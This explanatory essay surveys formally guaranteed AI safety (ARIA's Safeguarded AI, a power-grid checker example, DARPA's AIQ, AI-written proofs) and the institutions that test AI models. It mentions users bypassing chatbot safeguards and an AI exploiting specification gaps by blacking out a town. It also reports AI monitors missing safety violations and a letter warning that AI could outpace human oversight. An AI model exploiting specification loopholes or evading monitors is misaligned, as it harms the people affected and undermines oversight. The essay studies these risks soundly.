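Size is one reason for this indirect approach. Large language models have billions of parameters, and neural network verifiers already struggle with far smaller image classifiers. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, calls the weights of even a small language model completely intractable to reason about.

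Better verifiers would still need a property to prove. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, so a formal definition of harm would need a very detailed model of the world. Engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would have to find out what it believes.

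Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's co-authors, explains the way around this in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach by Nora Ammann, another co-author. In his example, an AI system may design any DNA sequence, but the machine that makes the DNA produces only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Engineers then have to verify the lock that enforces this restriction, which is a far smaller job than verifying the AI.

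### A proof for a small power grid

Dalrymple and colleagues' design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification, as long as the world model is accurate.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, his plan for the UK program, gives an example of a specification:

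P(someone is harmed with the AI in control, and would not have been if it did nothing) < 1/10,000.

The AI has to supply a proof certificate, which contains enough detail for a simple, verified program to confirm that the proof is correct. As with a sudoku, checking the answer is easy even if finding it is hard, so engineers can leave the search to an AI they don't trust.

Suppose a town gets its electricity from a wind farm, a battery and a gas plant, and every 15 minutes an AI decides whether to run the gas plant. Leaving the plant off saves fuel. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) suggests rules such as always keeping a certain number of minutes of backup power. In this example, the rule is that the battery must always hold at least 20 megawatt-hours (MWh).

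The world model assumes that demand never exceeds the wind farm's output by more than 40 megawatts, so the battery loses at most 10 megawatt-hours in 15 minutes. It also assumes that the gas plant takes 15 minutes to start and then covers the whole shortfall.

As in runtime assurance, there is a trusted backup, which in this case just starts the gas plant. Before the AI may leave the plant off for another 15 minutes, the checker confirms that the backup would still work afterwards. If E is the energy in the battery, this means

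E − 10 − 10 ≥ 20.

The first 10 is the most the battery could lose while the plant is off, and the second is the most it could lose while the plant starts. With 45 MWh in the battery, the checker accepts the plan. With 38 MWh, the battery could fall to 18 MWh, so the checker rejects the plan and starts the plant immediately, which leaves at least 28 MWh. Every plan the checker accepts leaves the backup able to work at the next step, so the rule holds for as long as the assumptions do, regardless of how many parameters the AI has.

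However, the assumptions may not hold. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A year has 35,040 steps of 15 minutes, so an ε of one in a million guarantees only a 96.6% chance of keeping the rule for a year. Dalrymple compares his approach to nuclear safety, where the chance of dangerous failure must often be below 1 in 10,000 per year. To guarantee that level of safety, ε would have to be about 3 in a billion, and demonstrating such a low error rate from experience would take around 30,000 years of error-free records.

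NASA had the same problem with flight computers, but here it concerns the world model. Engineers can avoid some of it by relying on physical limits. If the town's cables can carry only 40 megawatts, demand can't exceed that even on the hottest day. But no physical limit ensures that the gas plant will start.

Real grids are also much more complicated. *Power System CBFs* (2026) cites work that formally verified a standard test grid with 30 buses, or connection points, without simplifying the model. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) handles 1,354 buses by using a weaker, statistical certificate that limits the risk of missing an overload after one component fails. The certificate works for any controller, but the researchers left a full test with a learned controller for future work.

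### What happened to Safeguarded AI?

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a funding agency modelled on DARPA, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI. The program started in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple's plan had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. He promised a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as grid balancing, where AI would beat existing operations on performance and robustness. The field had to be one where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

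In April 2025 ARIA funded nine teams to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA also planned to give £18 million to a nonprofit that would train AI to write world models, find proofs and produce controllers that could pass the checks.

ARIA cancelled the £18 million award that November, shortly before applications closed, and put the money into the mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and that many of the abilities he wanted to fund would probably arrive anyway. He already thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the applicants.

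ARIA then dropped its second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. The reason given in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is that progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. This mattered because a gatekeeper protects people only if dangerous models have to go through it. After succeeding Dalrymple as director, Ammann published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

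The results so far are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of their work. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two results from a project on power grids: a method for coordinating large numbers of devices such as car batteries and heat pumps, and a way for AI data centres to help stabilise the grid by adjusting their power use. Both could be useful, but neither is a proof certificate, and ARIA has not announced a certified AI controller in any field.

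ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. These projects are more likely to succeed because computer programs are already formal objects, and engineers don't have to predict physical conditions such as wind. For the same reason, their success would be weaker evidence that the original plan could work for a power grid.

### Predicting when a model will succeed

Through its AI Quantified program (AIQ), DARPA seeks mathematical guarantees for large models, but these guarantees are about performance. DARPA acknowledged in its call for proposals that methods for guaranteeing what AI systems can do did not exist. The program's hypothesis is that new mathematics, combined with better measurement, can provide them.

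DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ) criticises current evaluations for quizzing AI as one would quiz a person, when rewording a question might change the answer. Suppose a model answers 90% of 1,000 logistics questions correctly. This is good evidence of how it will perform on similar questions from the same source, but not on longer or more unusual ones. An AIQ theory might predict that the model will score at least 85% on those questions, and state the conditions under which this holds. A score of 70% under those conditions would show that the theory is wrong.

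Some teams develop the theories and others test them, much as in DARPA's GARD program. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the company's $3.7 million contract to build MAGNET, software that checks the theories' predictions on full-scale models and generates difficult, unusual problems. GrantExec's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* lists three levels of ambition: single problems, classes of problems, and "natural" classes.

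Work began only recently. DARPA awarded SRI's contract in May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). By December Kitware had a workshop paper on "evaluation cards", which record what a developer claims about a system and under what constraints. In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, the abstract for his 2026 conference talk, AIQ program manager Shafto promises to take stock after one year. He mentions "promising avenues" but gives no figures. DARPA has not yet announced a guarantee for any particular model.

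If AIQ works, safety institutes could learn more from a model's failure on one of their tests. DARPA wants to know when abilities will not appear as well as when they will, and a theory that put a reliable upper limit on a model's hacking skill would be valuable in a safety case. But a guarantee of high performance does not guarantee safety, since a model that reliably solves chemistry problems may solve harmful ones just as reliably.

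### Cheaper proofs

Until recently, proving software correct took too much work for most projects. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the small core of an operating system, whose 9,300 lines took about 27 person-years to verify, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. Still, DARPA's HACMS program (2012–2017) built verified flight-control software, including some for a crewed helicopter, that expert attackers could not break.

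AI is reducing the work needed to prove that software meets its specification. In a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf models wrote code that passed a mechanical proof check for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026 the Lean FRO, a nonprofit that develops the proof language Lean, used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, into Lean. It also used the AI to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

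AI suits this work because a wrong proof does little harm. The checker rejects it and the model tries again, so engineers have to trust only the checker. Relying on an AI reviewer's opinion that the code looked safe would be much riskier.

Companies have led the development of AI that can write proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, and the zlib team used a model with no special training in theorem proving. The companies' lead is also why ARIA cancelled its machine-learning award. ARIA's cybersecurity teams can use any AI available to them. They work in eight-week sprints, and independent attackers test what they produce in each one.

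But someone still has to decide what to prove. The zlib theorem says that, for every file x,

decompress(compress(x)) = x.

A useless program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy the theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover a malicious file that no compressor produced, which an attacker might send. Further theorems could rule out both problems, but only if somebody thought of those problems first.

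A powerful AI could make a weak specification more dangerous. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests because a proof has to cover every case, but the AI can still exploit whatever the specification leaves out. If the AI in the grid example could also disconnect customers, it could keep the battery full by blacking out the town.

Even carefully written specifications can contain mistakes, as Collins found with the AAMP5 chip. Ammann expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, so ARIA is funding tools that help people write and examine them. Proofs cannot determine which risks are acceptable, and ARIA also funds research on how the people affected should decide that.

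### Is "guaranteed" the right word?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't make powerful AI safe enough. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of the most dangerous systems to meet the kind of standard society already sets for aircraft and nuclear plants.

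Software engineers usually object that bridges don't come with guarantees either. Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers' models give estimates, and that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The proof covered bugs in the code but not the landing itself, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission will fail.

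Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the world models. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which was about the limit of the science at the time. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people could require simulating whole human bodies for years.

Ammann replies that a world model has to be true but doesn't have to be exact. "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true without predicting the exact temperature, just as the grid's 40-megawatt limit doesn't predict demand. Omohundro's approved list likewise avoids the need to simulate a body. These are good answers for grids and DNA machines, although the biosafety board still has to decide what goes on the list.

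Mathematical guarantees are much less convincing for a chatbot. One commenter on Ammann's post asked how anybody could put safe limits on human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible human behaviours and proving the system safe for each one. Hardly any message will be provably safe if the set includes everything a person might do after reading it, but somebody may do something that a smaller set leaves out.

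They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a strong argument for writing the assumptions down, but explicit assumptions can still be false. Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach only moves the problem, because its advocates now have to show that the world model matches reality.

He also thinks it would be pointless to monitor a system that really had a guarantee. The advocates have the better argument here, because a monitor can detect when the world stops matching the model. But this means the guarantee holds only while the model matches the world, a condition the name "guaranteed safe AI" leaves out.

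Dickson also objects that a buyer can't tell whether the machine in front of them, or the remote chatbot they are using, is the one the proof describes. Ammann's 2026 plan treats this as an open problem and points to work on cryptography and supply-chain security that might help.

Hatfield-Dodds called the whole agenda vaporware and asked for a demonstration. A defender answered that the main paper was less than a year old and that ARIA's projects would serve as tests. ARIA has since cancelled the two parts of its program that would have tested the idea most directly. Its new projects will mainly test whether AI can help prove software and hardware secure. Hatfield-Dodds already favours using AI to build verified software, but he doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

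## How do the incentives of public laboratories differ from those of universities and companies?

Public laboratories have no product to sell, and their staff depend less on publishing original papers than academics do. They can spend years on repetitive tests and publish unfavorable findings about anyone's product, as long as the current government allows it. In June 2026, US officials told the US center to stop publishing its reports on AI models. University researchers are freer to publish but need results that look new, and companies need to release products.

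### What each sector is likely to neglect

Suppose another month of safety tests would cost a company $10 million in delayed sales and lower the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost the company $500 million in lost customers and repairs, and would cost other people $5 billion. The tests would be worth $5 million to the company (1% of $500 million), so it would save money by skipping them. They would be worth $55 million to the company and everyone else combined. If courts made the company pay a tenth of other people's losses, the tests would be worth $10 million to it, and it would break even.

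A company in this position should be good at finding faults that its customers would notice. It has less reason to look for harm to outsiders or to publish the failures it finds.

In universities, the risk is that worthless methods look good by luck. If 20 teams each test a useless method that has a 5% chance of doing well in a trial, the chance that at least one does well is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Journals that accept only successes will publish any that do well, and readers won't hear about the failures. Repeating a trial would probably expose the mistake, but repeating someone else's work does little to advance a researcher's career.

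An official can lose a job or a budget for publishing an unwelcome finding, while few people notice when a report is never published. For example, a public laboratory might test 100 models and find serious problems in 20. If it releases all 80 reassuring reports but only 10 of the worrying ones, readers will see problems in 10 of 90 models, or 11% instead of 20%, even though every report is accurate. The bias can also favor worrying findings, since warnings help a government that wants a treaty on AI argue for one.

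Public agencies and companies sometimes allow unfavorable results to be published despite these incentives. NASA published the review that embarrassed its own contractor over SIFT, and Boeing let university researchers report how often TaxiNet failed.

### Papers and benchmarks

Thirteen published defences against altered images failed when outsiders attacked them, which is consistent with the incentives of academic publishing. Outside checks are rare, partly because rebuilding someone else's defence can take much longer than testing it. A researcher who could write a new paper in that time has little reason to check an old one.

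But breaking thirteen defences at once is also a new result, so it can help a researcher's career. Academic incentives seem to work well for exposing spectacular failures but poorly for routine replication.

Some early TrojAI detectors scored very well on the released models but did worse when NIST ran them on its hidden models, so a paper based only on the released models could have reported high scores in good faith. NIST, a public laboratory, corrected for this weakness in academic research by training thousands of models for other people to study, which is work that few academics would want to do.

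Researchers can also change their own incentives. The yearly competition for neural network verifiers gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for an incorrect one. A tool that guesses, and is right with probability p, gains on average only if

10p − 150(1 − p) > 0,

which means p has to be above 93.75%. This makes careless answers expensive, but it doesn't make the questions more useful, because a team earns nothing for working out which property a pilot would care about.

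*Flying blind into the AI age*, by Osborne and Barez of Oxford (2026), argues that the world urgently needs better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI. The shortage may be partly due to academic incentives and to most academics' lack of access to the most capable models before release.

### Who decides what a company's researchers may say?

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

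The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company has good reasons to protect secrets, and safety researchers can mishandle them like anyone else. But OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the breach and chose the punishment in a dispute about contact with people who check its work. Even if its account is accurate, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell an evaluator.

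Evaluators' own reports can also be incomplete. Liam Byrne, a member of the UK parliament, told the prime minister in November that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's report on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The redactions might protect security, trade secrets or the company's reputation, and readers who see only the redacted version can't tell which.

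The prediction that companies neglect what customers don't see also has some support. In *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that AI companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they run internally.

The profit motive can't fully explain why researchers skip precautions. UK AISI had nothing to sell, yet it ran its July 2026 cyber tests without monitoring them. Precautions slow work down in any organisation, and outsiders rarely notice that they are missing until something goes wrong.

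### The halt to the US center's reports

In spring 2026 the US center seemed to be gaining influence. It signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for innovation without guardrails.

A month later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order on AI and security. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The center could still test models and share the results inside government.

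The administration worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. This is a serious reason for some secrecy. A detailed report on a model's hacking ability could show criminals which model to use and what to ask it, and show a foreign government which weaknesses the US had found.

But that argument applies mainly to the tasks and transcripts. For years, NIST has published scores for face recognition and trojan detection while keeping its test data secret. A score alone might help an attacker choose a model, but developers publish scores too, and UK AISI had published its findings on Mythos Preview two months earlier. A shorter report seems to offer as much protection as a complete halt.

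In a letter on 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to reconsider (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He accepted the need to protect critical systems and praised the expertise of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity. He asked that the center continue its work alongside other agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help outside researchers and companies build better tests.

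He also pointed out that the center had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and had found security flaws in DeepSeek's. This was probably a shrewd argument for the administration, but it shows how political approval can shape a laboratory's output, since a report on a rival country's product is easier to defend than one on an American company's model.

The disclosures since June are consistent with this. The center's joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 became public, and so did its chemistry test, through its partner Scale AI. But these are only two cases, and the security argument for withholding weaknesses is stronger for American models, so the disclosures don't prove that anyone selected results for political reasons.

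OpenAI had called for a stronger center a week before the news of the halt. A company can benefit from independent tests because customers have more reason to believe a government laboratory than the company's own marketing. The benefit is smaller if customers can't read the results.

### One official, the standard and the verdict

The halt resulted from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Developers can choose whether to participate.

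The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The government then asks for access to such a model for up to 30 days before the developer first releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

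The NSA's director helps set the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outside experts can catch errors. According to Budd, the director also decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

A threshold set too low would delay harmless models, and a benchmark that missed an important kind of attack would let a dangerous one through. In both cases, the people best placed to notice the mistake would be those who made it. The NSA also has mixed interests. It defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so a model that is good at hacking could be useful to it.

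The other two agencies could in principle challenge the NSA. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

Outsiders have also had trouble learning how the tests work. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project. The two had reached an agreement in September after the nonprofit sued under the Freedom of Information Act. A classified benchmark has to stay secret to be useful, but the government could publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners and has not done so.

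### Is it bad for a laboratory to be close to power?

When the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. He said the center would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). A year later, the same administration was citing national security to stop the center's reports. Politicians changed the purpose of the staff's technical work twice in a year, though the work itself may have changed little.

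On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Budd had addressed his letter to both men. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

By November, staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. According to the same story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

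The second argument deserves some weight. The center is small, and a good evaluation is of little use if the people who make decisions about AI never read it. UK AISI is also close to decision-makers, since it is part of a government department and writes directly to the prime minister.

UK AISI is close to government, but it publishes its results, so outside experts can compare them with what ministers claim. Car crash tests work in a similar way, since the US government runs them, publishes the data and sets safety standards. The US center is now also close to government but does not publish its reports. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but outsiders would struggle to find out without the reports.

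### Seventeen days without early access

UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it relies on their goodwill, and most of the leading companies are American.

In September 2026 the White House asked those companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to press reports cited in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). UK AISI regained access after 17 days. A company can release a model in that time, and a test that finishes after the release can't influence the decision to release.

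Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that UK AISI should depend less on early access. They suggest that it help build Britain's assurance industry and do more research on subjects such as verifying what AI agents have done. They also think it could be an honest broker because neither AI superpower controls it. That independence is a reason to trust it, but the episode shows that it also leaves Britain with little power over the companies whose models it wants to test.

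A British law could require companies to give access, but it might not have helped much in September, when the companies' own government asked them to withhold the models. For now UK AISI is relying on cooperation. It said in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

An institute that depends on goodwill could be tempted to soften its findings. UK AISI's published work shows little sign of this and includes unflattering results for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Withheld reports would be easier to detect than softened ones, but outsiders can't see which tests the institute has chosen not to publish.

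Public bodies can also have ties to companies through the people who lead them. Matt Clifford, chair of the UK funding agency ARIA, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep his public post. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the science committee, Chi Onwurah, called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information that ARIA obtains from the projects it funds. She doesn't allege in her letter that he influenced any grant, and ARIA had cancelled its machine-learning award the previous November. But when a funding agency has to decide what to leave to AI companies, nobody should have reason to suspect its chair of favouring one of them.

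### The letter of 29 November

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, UK AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), give a much broader warning than a report on a single model would. They begin by noting that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and they cite evidence that this is speeding up development. They call it highly uncertain how far this will go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement.

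*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of the rest of what De Zoete and Burnikell wrote. They said that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and they found no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will work on more capable systems. AI could therefore take over more of its own development, and speed it up, while people become less able to monitor it. They concluded, again with high uncertainty, that on the current course AI's abilities could outpace human oversight and control, with potentially significant harm.

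Faisal reports that, according to Anthropic, AI led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its September use of research agents at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

In UK AISI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed transcripts for known safety violations and missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Companies that hope to use AI to supervise AI would need to know why seeing the chain of thought made the reviewer worse.

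The letter was also politically useful. Burnham had already promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asked UK AISI to publish the letter on 30 November, the day he called for an international agreement on AI. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to companies. UK AISI stands to gain from a warning that makes its work more important, just as the US center might gain from reassuring an administration that wants faster innovation.

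Still, the letter reads more like a technical judgment than a campaign document. It stresses its authors' uncertainty and admits that no known method solves the problem, including those their own institute has developed.

The politics is clearer in how others described the letter. Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee, then added in his own words that AI improving itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". Within hours, the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story, attributed that phrase to the letter, presenting a politician's impression as a laboratory's finding. Anybody could check who had said what, because the government had published the letter and Byrne had published the transcript.

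### Would contract laboratories be more independent?

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as independent assessors under Executive Order 14409. It names four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The centers would assess the government's standards for evaluating models, and cleared officials would still make the final decision.

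These laboratories are well suited to the work because they have secure buildings and experienced staff, and already work with the agencies developing the benchmark. Their sponsorship agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Few university groups could handle the classified material, and a commercial evaluator may hope for more business from the company it is testing. The federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the laboratories already have defence contracts.

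The proposal deals with commercial pressure much better than with political pressure. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which would choose and pay the assessors. A center that embarrassed the NSA might find it harder to renew its contract. Lincoln Laboratory described the separation distances for large drones as perhaps needlessly large, which is some evidence that such laboratories will criticise an official standard. But that was a technical disagreement in which no one in the White House had much at stake.

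A second assessment is also much less useful if it uses the same test as the first. An assessor that reran the NSA's benchmark would probably miss most of the dangerous models that the NSA missed, just as separately written programs can fail on the same inputs.

The assessors should be free to write their own tests, and the proposal would be stronger if they could also tell Congress, in an unclassified statement, when they disagreed with the NSA. The federation also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. This recommendation is easier to adopt, and it would let companies see whether they qualify without revealing anything about the classified tests.

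## How long do public assurance programs and tools last?

Public institutions tend to outlive their assurance teams, and a tool can outlive both if someone maintains it. If the team leaves, the institution keeps its legal powers and its agreements with companies but loses any knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as why an earlier proof failed. A tool preserves only what its developers put into the code and documentation, and without maintenance it gradually stops working as other software changes.

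Suppose two engineers maintain a verifier, and each has a 20% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that a particular one is still there after three years is 0.8³, or 51%. If they leave independently, the chance that at least one is still there is 1 − 0.49², or 76%, and whoever stays can train a replacement. But if they depend on the same government budget, both could lose their jobs at once, so the chance that at least one remains is lower than 76%.

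### Langley outlasted its sponsors

NASA's Langley center has the longest record. Its work on proof goes back to the SIFT contracts of the late 1970s and continued with the AAMP5 chip in the 1990s and DAIDALUS from 2017. In 2024 Dutle described the faults that a Langley team had found in the ADS-B requirements.

The group has lasted partly because it could look for money in another NASA program when one ended. NASA's *Past Program Sponsors* lists six programs that once supported the work, in fields such as aviation safety, computing and air traffic management.

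Even when a research group lasts, a line of its research may not. Around 2002, NASA's aviation safety program was paying two companies, Barron Associates and Goodrich Aerospace, to develop ways of certifying neural networks that stop learning before they enter service. NASA had seen the problem about 15 years before Reluplex, but the methods that verifiers use today came much later, mainly from universities.

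The group's staff has changed too. NASA lists ten former civil servants from the group, twice as many as the group employed around 2000. They include Ricky Butler, who helped write the case against relying on tests. Three of the others now work for Amazon, two teach or do research at universities, and one moved to another NASA center. The group has probably replaced most of its staff at least once, which was possible because new people arrived while experienced ones were still there.

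The PVS prover has helped to give the work continuity. The AAMP5 team was using it in 1993, and Conrad and colleagues used it in 2022 to check FRET's translations. SRI created PVS, but NASA has built a modern editor for it and an extension for reasoning about systems that combine software with continuous motion, such as aircraft. A newcomer to Langley can therefore learn one prover and reuse theories proved decades ago.

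### NASA's budget came back, but its staff did not

NASA's Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance challenge, which produced many of the tools for learned components, was time-limited from the start. The agency archived Brat's slides for the closing workshop in April 2025. Of the 16 entries in his software list, 15 have a named contact, and the other, a tool for analysing live data streams, is marked "not maintained".

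Some of the tools depended on very few people. Brat names two researchers each for FRET and SafeDNN, but only one each for Ogma and R2U2. This made the tools vulnerable in 2025, when nearly 4,000 NASA employees, about 20% of the workforce, chose to resign or retire early, according to the American Institute of Physics. At that rate, a tool with one researcher had about a one-in-five chance of losing that person.

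They made that choice before Congress had settled the agency's next budget. The White House had proposed cutting aeronautics by 37% for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) shows a slightly deeper cut for the program that contained the assurance challenge, from $148.1 million in 2024 to $88.1 million. Langley could have lost 672 jobs under the plan, according to JoJack (2025), *NASA Langley could lose 672 jobs under Trump’s proposed budget*.

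Managers had to prepare in case the cut happened. On 30 September, Robert Pearce, the head of NASA aeronautics, said in a webinar that he was looking at a reduction of about 40%. "We have had lots of folks leave," he added (Aerospace America, 2025).

Congress then rejected the cut. The Congressional Research Service (2026) gives the figures for aeronautics:

| Fiscal year and stage | Millions of dollars |
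|---|---|
| 2025, final | 935 |
| 2026, White House request | 589 |
| 2026, House committee | 775 |
| 2026, Senate committee | 950 |
| 2026, final | 935 |
| 2027, White House request | 610 |

In July 2026 NASA moved $11.5 million of its 2026 aeronautics budget to construction, leaving $923.5 million, according to OpenOMB, which publishes federal spending documents. Inflation has a larger effect. Aeronautics has received $935 million every year since 2023, so if prices rise by 3% a year, the 2026 budget buys more than 8% less than the 2023 budget did.

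The final budget figures for NASA's aeronautics research don't show the disruption it went through in 2025. Congress rejected a large cut proposed by the White House, but rebuilding a team takes years even when its funding is restored. The White House has already asked for another large cut in 2027, and experienced engineers with offers from companies may leave before Congress decides on it.

NASA also reorganised. The fiscal year 2026 chart in Pearce's *NASA Aeronautics* (2025) has no System-Wide Safety project and lists some safety assurance work under an air traffic management project. NASA's *System-Wide Safety Project Description*, updated in June 2026, still lists the assurance challenge as current, but the chart and the closing workshop are better evidence because NASA may not have rewritten the web page's text.

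At least two of the tools outlived the challenge. NASA planned another release of Ogma for November 2025 and invited outsiders to contribute code. The free operating system Debian added version 1.12.0 of one of Ogma's components in February (Debian 2026). Chakraborty and colleagues cite a 2026 tutorial on FRET by four people, including both researchers Brat names in connection with the tool. Someone who built each tool was still working on it, and this seems to have mattered more than whether the challenge was still open.

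### A proved kernel loses its laboratory

DARPA's programs have planned end dates. GARD was planned to last 48 months, SABER is planned to last 24, and HACMS, which aimed to produce software that attackers could not break, ran from 2012 to 2017. Researchers can prepare for a known end date, but afterwards nobody is responsible for maintaining what they made. HACMS partly avoided this problem by using a tool that already had a long-term team working on it.

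That tool was the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and decides which programs may use which parts of the computer. The Australian team that built it proved that no program can read or change another's memory without explicit permission. On a drone, this isolation could stop an attacker who had taken over the camera software from altering the flight controller. It could also protect the monitor and the trusted backup in a runtime assurance system.

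In 2009 the team reported that the proof covered about 8,700 lines of C and had taken roughly 20 person-years, less than Ammann's figure of 27. The proof assumed that another 600 lines, written in assembly language, were correct. In HACMS, the team's engineers moved the control systems of autonomous ground and air vehicles onto seL4, according to Data61's *seL4 developers launch open source foundation*.

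The team, Trustworthy Systems, started at NICTA, a national research centre. In 2015 NICTA became part of Data61, the digital arm of CSIRO, Australia's government research agency. By then the team had a finished proof and a prominent American customer.

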